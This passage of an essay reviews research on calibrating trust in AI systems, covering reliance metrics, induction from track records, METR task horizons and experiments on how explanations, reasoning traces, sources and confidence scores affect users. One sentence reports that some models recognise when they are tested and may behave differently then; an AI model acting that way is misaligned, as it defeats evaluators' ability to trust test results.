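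A user who followed the system in a random 39% of disagreements would have exactly the right reliance level and no reliance loss. But this user would make only about 77 correct decisions, fewer than A, who always follows the system.

A's own result fits the framework less well. Because A always follows the system, the whole shortfall of 5.5 decisions counts as reliance loss. But A does not expect too much of the system on average. A follows it too often because A cannot tell easy cases from hard ones. A high reliance loss therefore does not prove that a person's general level of trust is too high, and researchers who want to know that still have to ask what the person expected.

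The division is still useful. Guo and colleagues applied it to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission test questions with an AI's help. Bansal's group had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo's group suggests that explanations should help users recognise when the AI is likely to fail rather than adjust their overall trust in it.

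The measured discrimination loss depends on the benchmark, which is hard to estimate. When every question is a different text, researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right about questions of exactly the same kind. In their main estimate, Guo and colleagues treat the recorded outcomes as if the ideal decision-maker could have known them, which sets the benchmark too high. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and report that their conclusions held.

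They also applied the benchmark to an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, in which the AI was so much better than the participants at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by overruling it. Such an experiment can show whether people follow a superior system, but little about whether they can tell its good advice from its bad.

### What current studies confuse

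Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. They left out studies that recorded only agreement or accuracy, so studies in the field as a whole probably measure reliance less carefully than these 22 do.

Even these studies do not share a definition. Ten use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares the advice only with the person's final decision. Ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and also consider the decision the person made before seeing the advice. Two look at whether the technology's influence on people is beneficial or harmful. Suppose a woman thinks a fake review is genuine, the system agrees with her, and she keeps her answer. On the traditional view, she has over-relied on the system. Schemmer and colleagues would exclude the case, because she might have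 made the same mistake without any advice.

The review's main text defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, but its appendix defines it as the number of correct first decisions that people changed to incorrect ones, divided by the number of cases in which the person and the system initially disagreed. The appendix measure depends heavily on the system's accuracy, because a more accurate system gives wrong advice in fewer of those cases. Over-reliance would then appear to fall even if users still accepted all the advice they were given.

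Raees and Papangelis mainly criticise researchers for confusing reliance with appropriate reliance. Eight of the 22 studies report how often people agreed with the system, and sixteen report how many final decisions were correct, but neither figure measures whether people followed the system in the right cases. Thirteen studies measure over-reliance and only eight measure under-reliance, so a method that simply makes people more suspicious will often look better than it is.

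Studies also use trust questionnaires alongside these measures, but Raees and Papangelis point out that people may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. Many studies also ask participants how sure they are of their own decisions. The review lists no question about how likely participants think the system is to be right in the case at hand, an estimate that a Brier score requires. Adding this question would take little effort, and the answers would help researchers distinguish users who expect too much of the system from those who accept too much risk.

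The experiments also don't closely resemble ordinary use. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or online workers, and seven used simulated AI systems. Nearly all the measures assume that each question has one correct answer and that the user accepts or rejects the advice as a whole. These assumptions suit a verdict that a mole is harmless better than a page of a chatbot's medical advice, which may be right about the mole and wrong about sunscreen. Most studies also treat each decision separately, and few follow users while a system's performance changes, so they provide little evidence about what Lee and See called temporal specificity.

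## How far can past performance justify trust in future behaviour?

Every measure of calibration compares people's expectations with known outcomes. The woman with the skin app, however, has to decide about a spot that no doctor has examined. If 95 of the app's last 100 "harmless" results were right, she can give the next one a 95% chance of being right only if she assumes that future cases will resemble past ones.

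David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that experience cannot prove that the future will resemble the past. This assumption has held so far, but we can infer that it will continue to hold only if we already assume it. Bertrand Russell later illustrated the danger of relying on it with the example of a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck.

Hume's argument applies to gravity as much as to AI, so it gives no special reason to doubt AI systems. But people who rely on a system can still ask how the assumption that the future will resemble the past might fail in their case. For an AI system, this means assuming that future cases will be of the same kinds as past ones, in similar proportions, and that the system will handle them as it did before.

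### What a clean record shows

Suppose both parts hold, and doctors have checked 300 randomly chosen "harmless" verdicts without finding an error. The failure rate may still not be zero, because an app that was wrong once in 1,000 verdicts would probably get through 300 without a mistake. If the failure rate is r, the chance of 300 correct verdicts in a row is

(1 − r)^300.

For r = 0.01, this is about 0.049, so an app that failed in 1% of cases or more would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. Statisticians say that the failure rate is below about 1% "with 95% confidence", a technical phrase unrelated to Luhmann's use of "confidence".

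After n cases without an error, the same bound is roughly 3/n. To support the 99.9% that the woman needed under Coleman's inequality, doctors would have to check about 3,000 verdicts without finding an error.

The cases also have to be independent. Six photographs of each of 50 spots would give 300 verdicts, but the app might make the same mistake on all six photographs of a spot. In the worst case, the record would count as only 50 cases, and the bound would be about 6%.

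A user's own experience is usually weaker evidence. If an assistant gives her 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and she notices only three of the errors, she will think it is right 97% of the time instead of 90%. With the skin app she may notice no errors for years, because a missed melanoma at first looks the same to her as a correct verdict.

### New kinds of cases

The bound does not cover cases unlike the ones doctors checked. Suppose a system has been right 96% of the time, but a fifth of future cases are of a new kind on which it is right only half the time. Its accuracy falls to

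0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.868,

or 86.8%. The share of wrong answers more than triples, from 4% to 13.2%, although the system itself has not changed. This could happen to a skin app if its maker started selling it in a country where most people have darker skin than the people in its test photographs, or if users began to photograph spots under their fingernails.

A larger test on the old kinds of cases would only have measured the 96% more precisely. Users who could recognise the new cases could keep following the system on the rest. But often nobody knows how common new kinds of cases will be or how well the system will handle them, so users face uncertainty in Knight's sense rather than risk.

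It can also be hard to say which cases are new. Every spot differs from all earlier ones, but most of the differences don't matter. Past performance can justify trust only if future cases resemble past ones in the features that affect the system's errors, and people may not notice those features. An ordinary mole under a yellow lamp may look familiar to the woman but be unlike anything in the app's training images.

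### One system, many success rates

People give general-purpose AI systems tasks that vary far more than photographs of skin. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures how a model's success depends on the length of a task, meaning how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed four times in five. METR estimates both by fitting a curve to the model's results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

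The two horizons can differ greatly. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Based on a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through these two points, the model's estimated chance of success is about 91% on a five-minute task, 63% on a two-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour task. Someone who wants at least an 80% chance of success could give it a 20-minute task but not a two-hour one.

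Newer models manage longer tasks, but their horizons are harder to measure. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Results for the same model also depend on which tasks the testers choose and how they analyse the results. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task set in January, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

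METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks. By the 3/n rule, even a model that never failed would have to complete about 300 independent tasks of similar length to support a 99% success rate.

An average can also hide large differences between tasks of the same length. METR found that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds at a task today, it will probably succeed at the same task tomorrow, but that success is much weaker evidence that it will succeed at a different task of the same length.

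How long a task takes people is an uneven guide to how difficult it is for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A user who has seen a model succeed at three-minute tasks can therefore expect similar results on 30-minute tasks. She should not extrapolate in the same way from 30 minutes to five hours, although that is also a tenfold increase.

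How well a system performs also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that coding agents inside the company completed without help 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful.

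Test tasks may also differ from the work people want done. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences: a computer can score every test task, no task involves other agents, and few require using resources economically or penalise mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that success on real work inside AI companies falls far short of what such tests suggest. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured 50% horizon of 12 hours. The models and tasks differ, so these figures cannot show how large the gap is. But METR itself says its horizons describe what a newcomer could do in that time, not an experienced employee who knows the project.

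### Systems that change

The system itself may change even if the cases it handles stay the same. Between February and April 2026, METR added GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 to its tracker, which later listed GPT-5.5 as not yet measured. An evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, so people can be using a new model before anyone outside the company that made it has measured it. By late November, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to *AI #196*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter.

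Many updates improve a system, so old evidence understates its current ability. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Someone who tried such an agent in March and gave up on it might rely too little on its successor. An update can also improve average performance while making the system worse at the one task a particular user needs.

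The tasks may change along with the system. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore understate or overstate the progress, depending on whether the newer tasks were harder or easier.

Individual users probably do something similar. A man whose assistant has written 50 good emails may trust it enough to ask it to draft a lease, though the emails are weak evidence of how well it will do that.

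Researchers have found that some models can recognise when someone is testing them, so they may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

### Trusting the process behind the record

People can also use evidence other than a track record. The philosopher Juan Manuel Durán and several colleagues argue that people can be justified in believing a system's outputs if they come from a reliable process, even if nobody can follow how the system works inside. They first developed this view, which they call computational reliabilism, for computer simulations and later applied it to medical AI.

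Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe a reliable algorithm as one that consistently produces scientifically valuable outputs more often than not. They list three kinds of evidence that a system is reliable:

- Technical performance: developers collected suitable data, built the software carefully and tested it with methods that fit its purpose.
- Scientific practice: the system or its data draw on established theories and findings.
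- Social scrutiny: scientists and others have tested the outputs, debated their limits and, where possible, replicated them.

Their example of scrutiny concerns BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified baricitinib as a promising treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers reported potential harms, notably more herpes infections in certain patients. The team that used the system agreed and became more cautious about recommending the drug for those patients. The debate helped identify people to whom the recommendation might not apply.

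All these indicators concern the past, so computational reliabilism doesn't solve Hume's problem. But they can give people reason to think particular future cases will resemble past ones. If the woman knows the developers tested the app on ordinary phone photographs of many skin tones, she has better reason to apply its success rate to her own spot. A good process can also cover more than one version of a system. If a company repeats its tests after every update, users don't have to rely on figures for a model that has been replaced.

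One objection to computational reliabilism is that a reliable system can still make rare but grave mistakes. Durán and Pozzi imagine a medical AI that usually agrees with oncologists but tells one cancer patient that he is healthy. Computational reliabilism would still count the system as reliable, and they ask whether physicians would be entitled to keep relying on it.

The answer depends on what the physicians learn from the mistake. A single error after 300 correct diagnoses raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from about 1% to about 1.6%. But if the physicians find that the patient had a type of tumour that was missing from the tests, they should stop relying on the system for such tumours. "More often than not" is also too low a standard for medicine. A system that was right 51% of the time would meet it, but nobody should skip a doctor's appointment because of that system's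 output.

The other objection, which Durán and Pozzi call "the tyranny of the few", is that people rarely have all the relevant indicators, so the few they do have may influence them too much. A company might publish an impressive accuracy figure without saying whose skin the system was tested on. It is unclear how many indicators would be enough.

### How people extrapolate

Most users have neither a test report nor a list of indicators, so they generalise from the answers they have seen. For their 2024 paper *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of such generalisations across 79 kinds of task. The examples show how people infer from a model's right or wrong answer to one question whether it will answer another correctly.

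People generalised in ways a computer program could predict, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. A person who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add two numbers, but the same inference may fail for a language model. The models in that study are now old, but the range from 79% to 25% in OpenAI's recent figures suggests that abilities remain uneven, and an impressive answer can still mislead people about what else a system can do.

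Users also have to decide what to infer from errors. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT and its hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. Among the 187 who used language models, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to calibrate their trust to the situation rather than mistrust everything.

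The answers show that many people distinguish between situations, but not that anyone's trust was calibrated, because the survey did not compare what participants expected with how often ChatGPT was right. Those whose trust stayed the same may have expected such errors all along, or they may have ignored good evidence.

One participant trusted the information "100%" if errors were acceptable, but only "70-80%" if it had to be correct. Higher stakes do not themselves make an answer less likely to be right, although important questions may also be harder. So this participant may have been describing Coleman's threshold for relying on an answer, which rises with the stakes.

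What people can learn from experience with an AI system depends on how they check its outputs. In the survey, 38% said they always verified outputs, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. Some participants who said they always checked also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically, so their claims are doubtful. Others checked only answers that seemed strange, which is a poor way to find plausible errors. Fourteen per cent did not know whether they had ever encountered a hallucination.

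At least two participants seem to have lost trust because the survey itself showed them an example of an AI error. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. Doubting all those answers after a single error is reasonable for someone who had not checked them. Until then, that participant had probably assumed there were no mistakes because they had not noticed any.

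### Trust as continued exploration

If both the cases a system handles and the system itself keep changing, past evidence cannot settle how much to trust it in future. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) argues that trust in AI systems that explain themselves "will always be exploratory". It recommends that users keep testing their reasons for accepting a system's outputs rather than aim for a single stable level of trust, and that they learn to anticipate when not to follow the system, even if it is working as designed.

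Hoffman and colleagues describe how a user's trust might develop. She begins cautiously, and a good explanation gives her justified trust. Then the system makes a mistake that no human would make, and she starts to doubt all its classifications, including those it usually gets right. With further explanations and more experience, she may work out which classifications she can trust.

A questionnaire at the end of an experiment would miss most of the changes in trust during it. Hoffman and colleagues found that none of the trust scales they reviewed treated trust as a process. They recommend measuring it repeatedly, for example after individual outputs or explanations, halfway through and at the end. Researchers could then see whether people overreact to one error and how long their trust takes to recover.

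A user who questioned every verdict would lose the time that trust saves her. Esposito's "controlled indifference" would let her keep exploring without checking constantly. She has most reason to look again after an update or a surprising error, or when she faces a new kind of task or the stakes rise.

The woman with the skin app could keep her photographs of spots that doctors have since diagnosed and run them through the app after each update. A few correct results would be weak evidence that the app will be right about the next spot. But if the new version classified a known melanoma as harmless, she would have good reason to stop relying on it.

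## What do explanations do to users' trust in experiments?

The woman with the skin app can learn from its track record how often its verdicts are right. An explanation of today's verdict might also help her judge whether that one is right. For about ten years, researchers have tested this by showing some people an AI system's answers with explanations and others the answers alone.

An explanation may change how much people trust a system on average, how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or what they decide. It can change one of these without changing the others. If a coloured edge made the woman trust every verdict slightly more, her average trust would rise, but she would be no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. She would then skip more appointments, both for harmless spots and for melanomas.

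### Four earlier experiments

In 2016, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who developed LIME, trained a deliberately bad classifier that separated wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. They showed its predictions to graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with explanations that displayed the snow. Fewer students trusted the classifier after seeing the explanations. The conditions favoured explanations, because the students knew what a bad classifier looks like and could see the fault in a single picture.

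In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict others' incomes with an AI's help. Confidence scores led participants to follow the AI more when it was more likely to be right. Local explanations, which list what counted towards a single prediction, did not have this effect. Even the confidence scores did not make their decisions more accurate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) attributes this to people being unable to tell right from wrong among predictions with similar scores.

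Gagan Bansal and his colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the law-school admission questions from this work.

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help. On hard mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI if they made its answer much easier to check. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. People therefore have little reason to check an answer if studying the explanation takes as long as doing the task themselves.

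### Reasons that raise acceptance

Most explanations in these early experiments highlighted words or listed features. Language models instead explain their answers in sentences, usually without being asked.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied what people infer from such text. They showed each of 301 people in the United States 40 exam or trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked for the probability that each answer was right.

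Steyvers and colleagues measured resolution as the chance that a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored 59% to 60%. The models' own probabilities for their answers, which participants never saw, scored 75% to 78%. The models therefore contained information about their reliability that people could not get from the explanations.

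Participants also expected the exam answers to be right more often than they were. The design may partly explain this. The researchers chose questions from across the range of the models' own probabilities, so GPT-3.5 answered only about 55% of its questions correctly and PaLM 2 about 50%. People who knew such models from easier questions may have had good reason to expect more. The selection doesn't explain the poor resolution as well, because it gave participants plenty of easy and hard cases to tell apart.

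In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Participants thought answers were more likely to be right after short explanations than after bare statements, and more likely still after long ones. But their resolution did not improve. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, and the data favoured no difference between the two.

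Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) examined whether people accept a language model's answers. In a preregistered experiment, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean details that support an answer, whether or not the model used them to reach it.

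| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct final answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. People who saw only the answer agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the experiment used only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

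Explanations also made participants less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Participants said they would probably ask one after 65% of Theta's wrong answers when they saw no explanation or sources, but after only 28% when they saw an explanation. The explanation seems to have replaced a check that many would otherwise have wanted to make.

However, more agreement can help if the model is accurate enough. Suppose a model was right 90% of the time, and people agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. They would answer about 63% of questions correctly if they saw only the model's answer, 69% with sources and 72% with an explanation. Sources alone would lead to more correct answers than an explanation alone only if the model was right less than about 75% of the time. So how much harm a persuasive explanation does depends heavily on how accurate the system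 is, and Theta was not very accurate.

### Do reasoning traces only persuade?

Some language models generate a long reasoning trace before they answer. The trace resembles a person's written reasoning, but researchers have found that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues tested how traces and other explanations affect people who cannot easily check an answer themselves.

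In one experiment, 125 high-school graduates judged whether the model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following: the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it.

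| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference in points | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |

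Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this well. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. They also told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided explanations did.

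The paper also states that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But this share was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. It was 43.9% with one-sided explanations, 41.9% with full traces and 40.9% with two-sided ones.

These differences are all uncertain. Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about seven points, even if we treat every judgement as independent. Two-sided explanations lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by just over seven points, or about one standard error. They are promising but need a larger test.

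Participants' ratings of helpfulness are more troubling. In 83% of responses to one-sided explanations, participants said that the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written it after the answer was given. For the real traces, the figure was only 56.5%.

Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the explanation helpful. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. They may have taken a trace that made no sense to them as a sign that the answer could be wrong.

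### Signs that an answer is wrong

Explanations from language models can also express uncertainty in words. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more likely to expect a right answer when the phrase was more confident, although each phrase appeared with both right and wrong answers.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the phrase fitted the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, by keeping only the ratings in which it did. In these ratings, people were better calibrated and had better resolution than people who had read the models' ordinary explanations. People might do better still if they could learn to rely on a model's wording, but nobody in the experiment used such a model.

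Sources had the clearest benefit in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. When Theta gave no explanation, links to sources raised participants' agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered their agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. The researchers randomly assigned who saw links with which answer, so this is stronger evidence than the simulation.

It is less clear how the links worked. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. For wrong answers without an explanation, people opened a source in about 28% of cases. If the links mattered only when people opened them, then in more than a third of those cases the sources must have led people to reject an answer they would otherwise have accepted. In written comments, 45 participants said they went against Theta's answer when a source contradicted it.

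Other participants found answers with links more credible. That did little harm here, because the links led to real and mostly accurate pages. Language models sometimes cite pages that do not exist or do not support the answer, and people who never open a link would not notice.

Participants also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, 69.7% of the time compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so participants may also have doubted those three answers for other reasons.

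### Telling people about the system as a whole

An app could also describe its general limits before anyone uses it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with a skin-lesion classifier much like the woman's app. In their preregistered study, 418 people in the United Kingdom each rated 15 of its predictions. Everyone saw a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how closely the picture resembled the classifier's training images, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction.

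The groups differed only in their introduction. A low-information group saw no example predictions. Three groups saw examples of reliable predictions, unreliable ones or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture slightly could change the prediction a lot.

Despite the warning, the fifth group trusted the predictions more than the low-information group did, averaging 0.731 compared with 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1. This does not show that admitting limits raises trust, because the fifth group had also seen examples, and its trust did not differ significantly from that of the three groups that saw examples without the warning. Perhaps any additional information would have had the same effect.

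The higher trust was also not clearly excessive. In every group, average trust did not differ significantly from the accuracy participants had encountered. When Ventura and colleagues compared trust with six measures of the classifier's performance, the low-information group and the fifth group differed in calibration on only three.

Ventura and colleagues stress that the predictions people happened to see mattered far more than the introduction. There were five sets of 15 predictions, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust was from performance, while the introduction explained about another 3%. But part of this difference is built into the measure. If two sets differ in accuracy, the same trust rating will be closer to the accuracy of one than of the other. The two effects are much closer in size in the trust ratings themselves, where the set explained 6.4% of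 the variation and the introduction another 5.4%.

The researchers had expected calibration to improve over the 15 predictions but found no evidence that it did. They could not test this properly, because their statistical models of calibration over time did not give reliable results. Participants also never found out which lesions were really melanomas, so they had little to learn from.

In the study, participants' ratings of their trust in a prediction correlated at 0.87 with their estimates of its accuracy and at 0.93 with their ratings of its trustworthiness. Lay users in this setting seem to treat "trust" largely as an expectation that a prediction will be correct, though philosophers may define the word differently.

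Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, studied maps that summarise how a system behaves across a whole dataset. Each map shows every image in the dataset as a point, marks whether the system's prediction for it is certain or uncertain, and includes a few example images, so it combines a global explanation with local ones. Of 196 German-speaking participants, 100 saw these maps for two systems that recognise handwritten digits, along with the systems' accuracy percentages. The other 96 saw only accuracy percentages, for a different pair of systems.

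People who saw the maps rated the system with fewer uncertain points as more trustworthy, giving it an average of 2.91 against 3.51 for the other system on a six-point scale where lower numbers meant more trust. Newen and colleagues take this as evidence that the maps support calibration. However, participants had received the same accuracy figures for both systems. The system with more uncertain points lacked a training technique that usually makes models more dependable, so people may well have ranked the two correctly. But a system that wrongly marked its mistakes as certain would also have fewer uncertain points, and people who only counted points would trust it more too. Of the 85 people who explained their rating, 36 cited the number of points and 29 cited the example images.

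The maps did not satisfy people more than percentages did, and they did not raise trust in the explanation. Newen and colleagues describe a difference in mistrust as statistically significant, but its p-value was 0.070, above the usual 0.05 limit they had used to plan the study.

### When people trust less but decide the same

People may need more than a better idea of when a system is wrong, because knowing that answer A is doubtful is of little use to someone who has no idea whether B, C or D is right. In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's own probability improved resolution but not people's answers. Across the exam questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right about 39% of the same questions.

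If an explanation makes the woman with the skin app doubt a verdict, she can see a doctor instead of diagnosing the spot herself. An experiment in which people must choose an answer on their own may therefore understate how useful a warning would be to her.

Other people know enough to correct an AI but lack the time. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each to evidence in the papers. The interface marks unsupported claims and shows relevant claims the answer left out. In an experiment, 26 researchers edited AI-written text, once with this interface and once with ordinary source citations.

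The researchers trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they did not rewrite its text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that this was because editing was tiring, time was short and the additional information cluttered the screen. They measured reliance by how much the edited text differed from the original. This measure is rough because rewriting three sound sentences changes the text more than correcting one seriously wrong number.

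Experts who strongly wanted to win behaved differently. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams, who drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents. For some questions, a team gave its own answer, then saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations before making a final decision.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two agents at random would have given the right answer 59.4% of the time, and always knowing which agent to believe would have raised that to 77.6%. By the researchers' count, teams abandoned a right answer for an agent's wrong one in 1.7% of cases and kept a wrong answer despite a right suggestion in 3.9%.

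No team played without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to these results. An observer who coded the teams' discussions found that players based 54.8% of their revisions on agreement between the agents, 35% on their own knowledge, and only 4.4% on explanations and 2.2% on confidence scores.

The teams were wise not to use the agents' confidence scores more. When they went by a score, they were right 52.3% of the time. Different developers had built the agents, and a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. One agent interrupted a question describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with a score of 90%. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

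Agreement could also mislead the players. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of cases. People may treat a second opinion as independent evidence even when the agent has made the same mistake.

The teams did improve with practice. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams chose the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75% later. They also learned from results alone in another part of the game, where any agent the team had not muted could answer without showing the team anything first. Eight of the nine teams scored higher by muting agents than they would have by leaving them all on, though they rarely muted them at the best moment. Unlike the people who rated skin lesions, the players found out which answers were right.

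### What useful explanations have in common

An explanation can help people recognise a wrong answer only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this precise. Suppose a user sees some feature of an explanation, such as a contradiction or a supporting source. Then

odds that the answer is right = earlier odds × P(feature if right)/P(feature if wrong).

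Kim and colleagues created their explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, and it supplied reasons for the wrong answers too. If a model can write three fluent sentences in support of any answer, those sentences should not change the user's expectation.

Contradictions are more informative. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, and none of the 12 for right answers did. A user who spots a contradiction should therefore reject the answer. If she finds none, the fraction is 1/(9/12), or about 1.33, so if she began with even odds, she should now give the answer a 57% chance of being right. An answer with a consistent explanation deserves only slightly more trust than an answer without an explanation.

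The same test separates good confidence scores from bad ones. In the work by Steyvers and colleagues, a model's answers were usually better when it gave them a higher probability. But the trivia players could learn almost nothing about which answer was better by comparing scores from different developers' agents.

People must also be able to notice the difference without too much work, as Vasconcelos and her colleagues argued. Anyone can see that 213 million is about half of 430 million. Opening three links takes longer, and most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened any. PaperTrail's detailed evidence was useful to researchers with time to read it, but the researchers in the study were working under time pressure.

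The features that make an explanation convincing often differ from those that predict a right answer. Gor and colleagues extracted 57 features from the agents' explanations and tested how well each predicted whether an answer was right and whether players chose it. A language model's ratings of how well an explanation showed understanding of the question predicted right answers 76% of the time, and its ratings of coherence did so 72% of the time. Players' choices depended more on whether an explanation contained quotations and resembled the question in wording.

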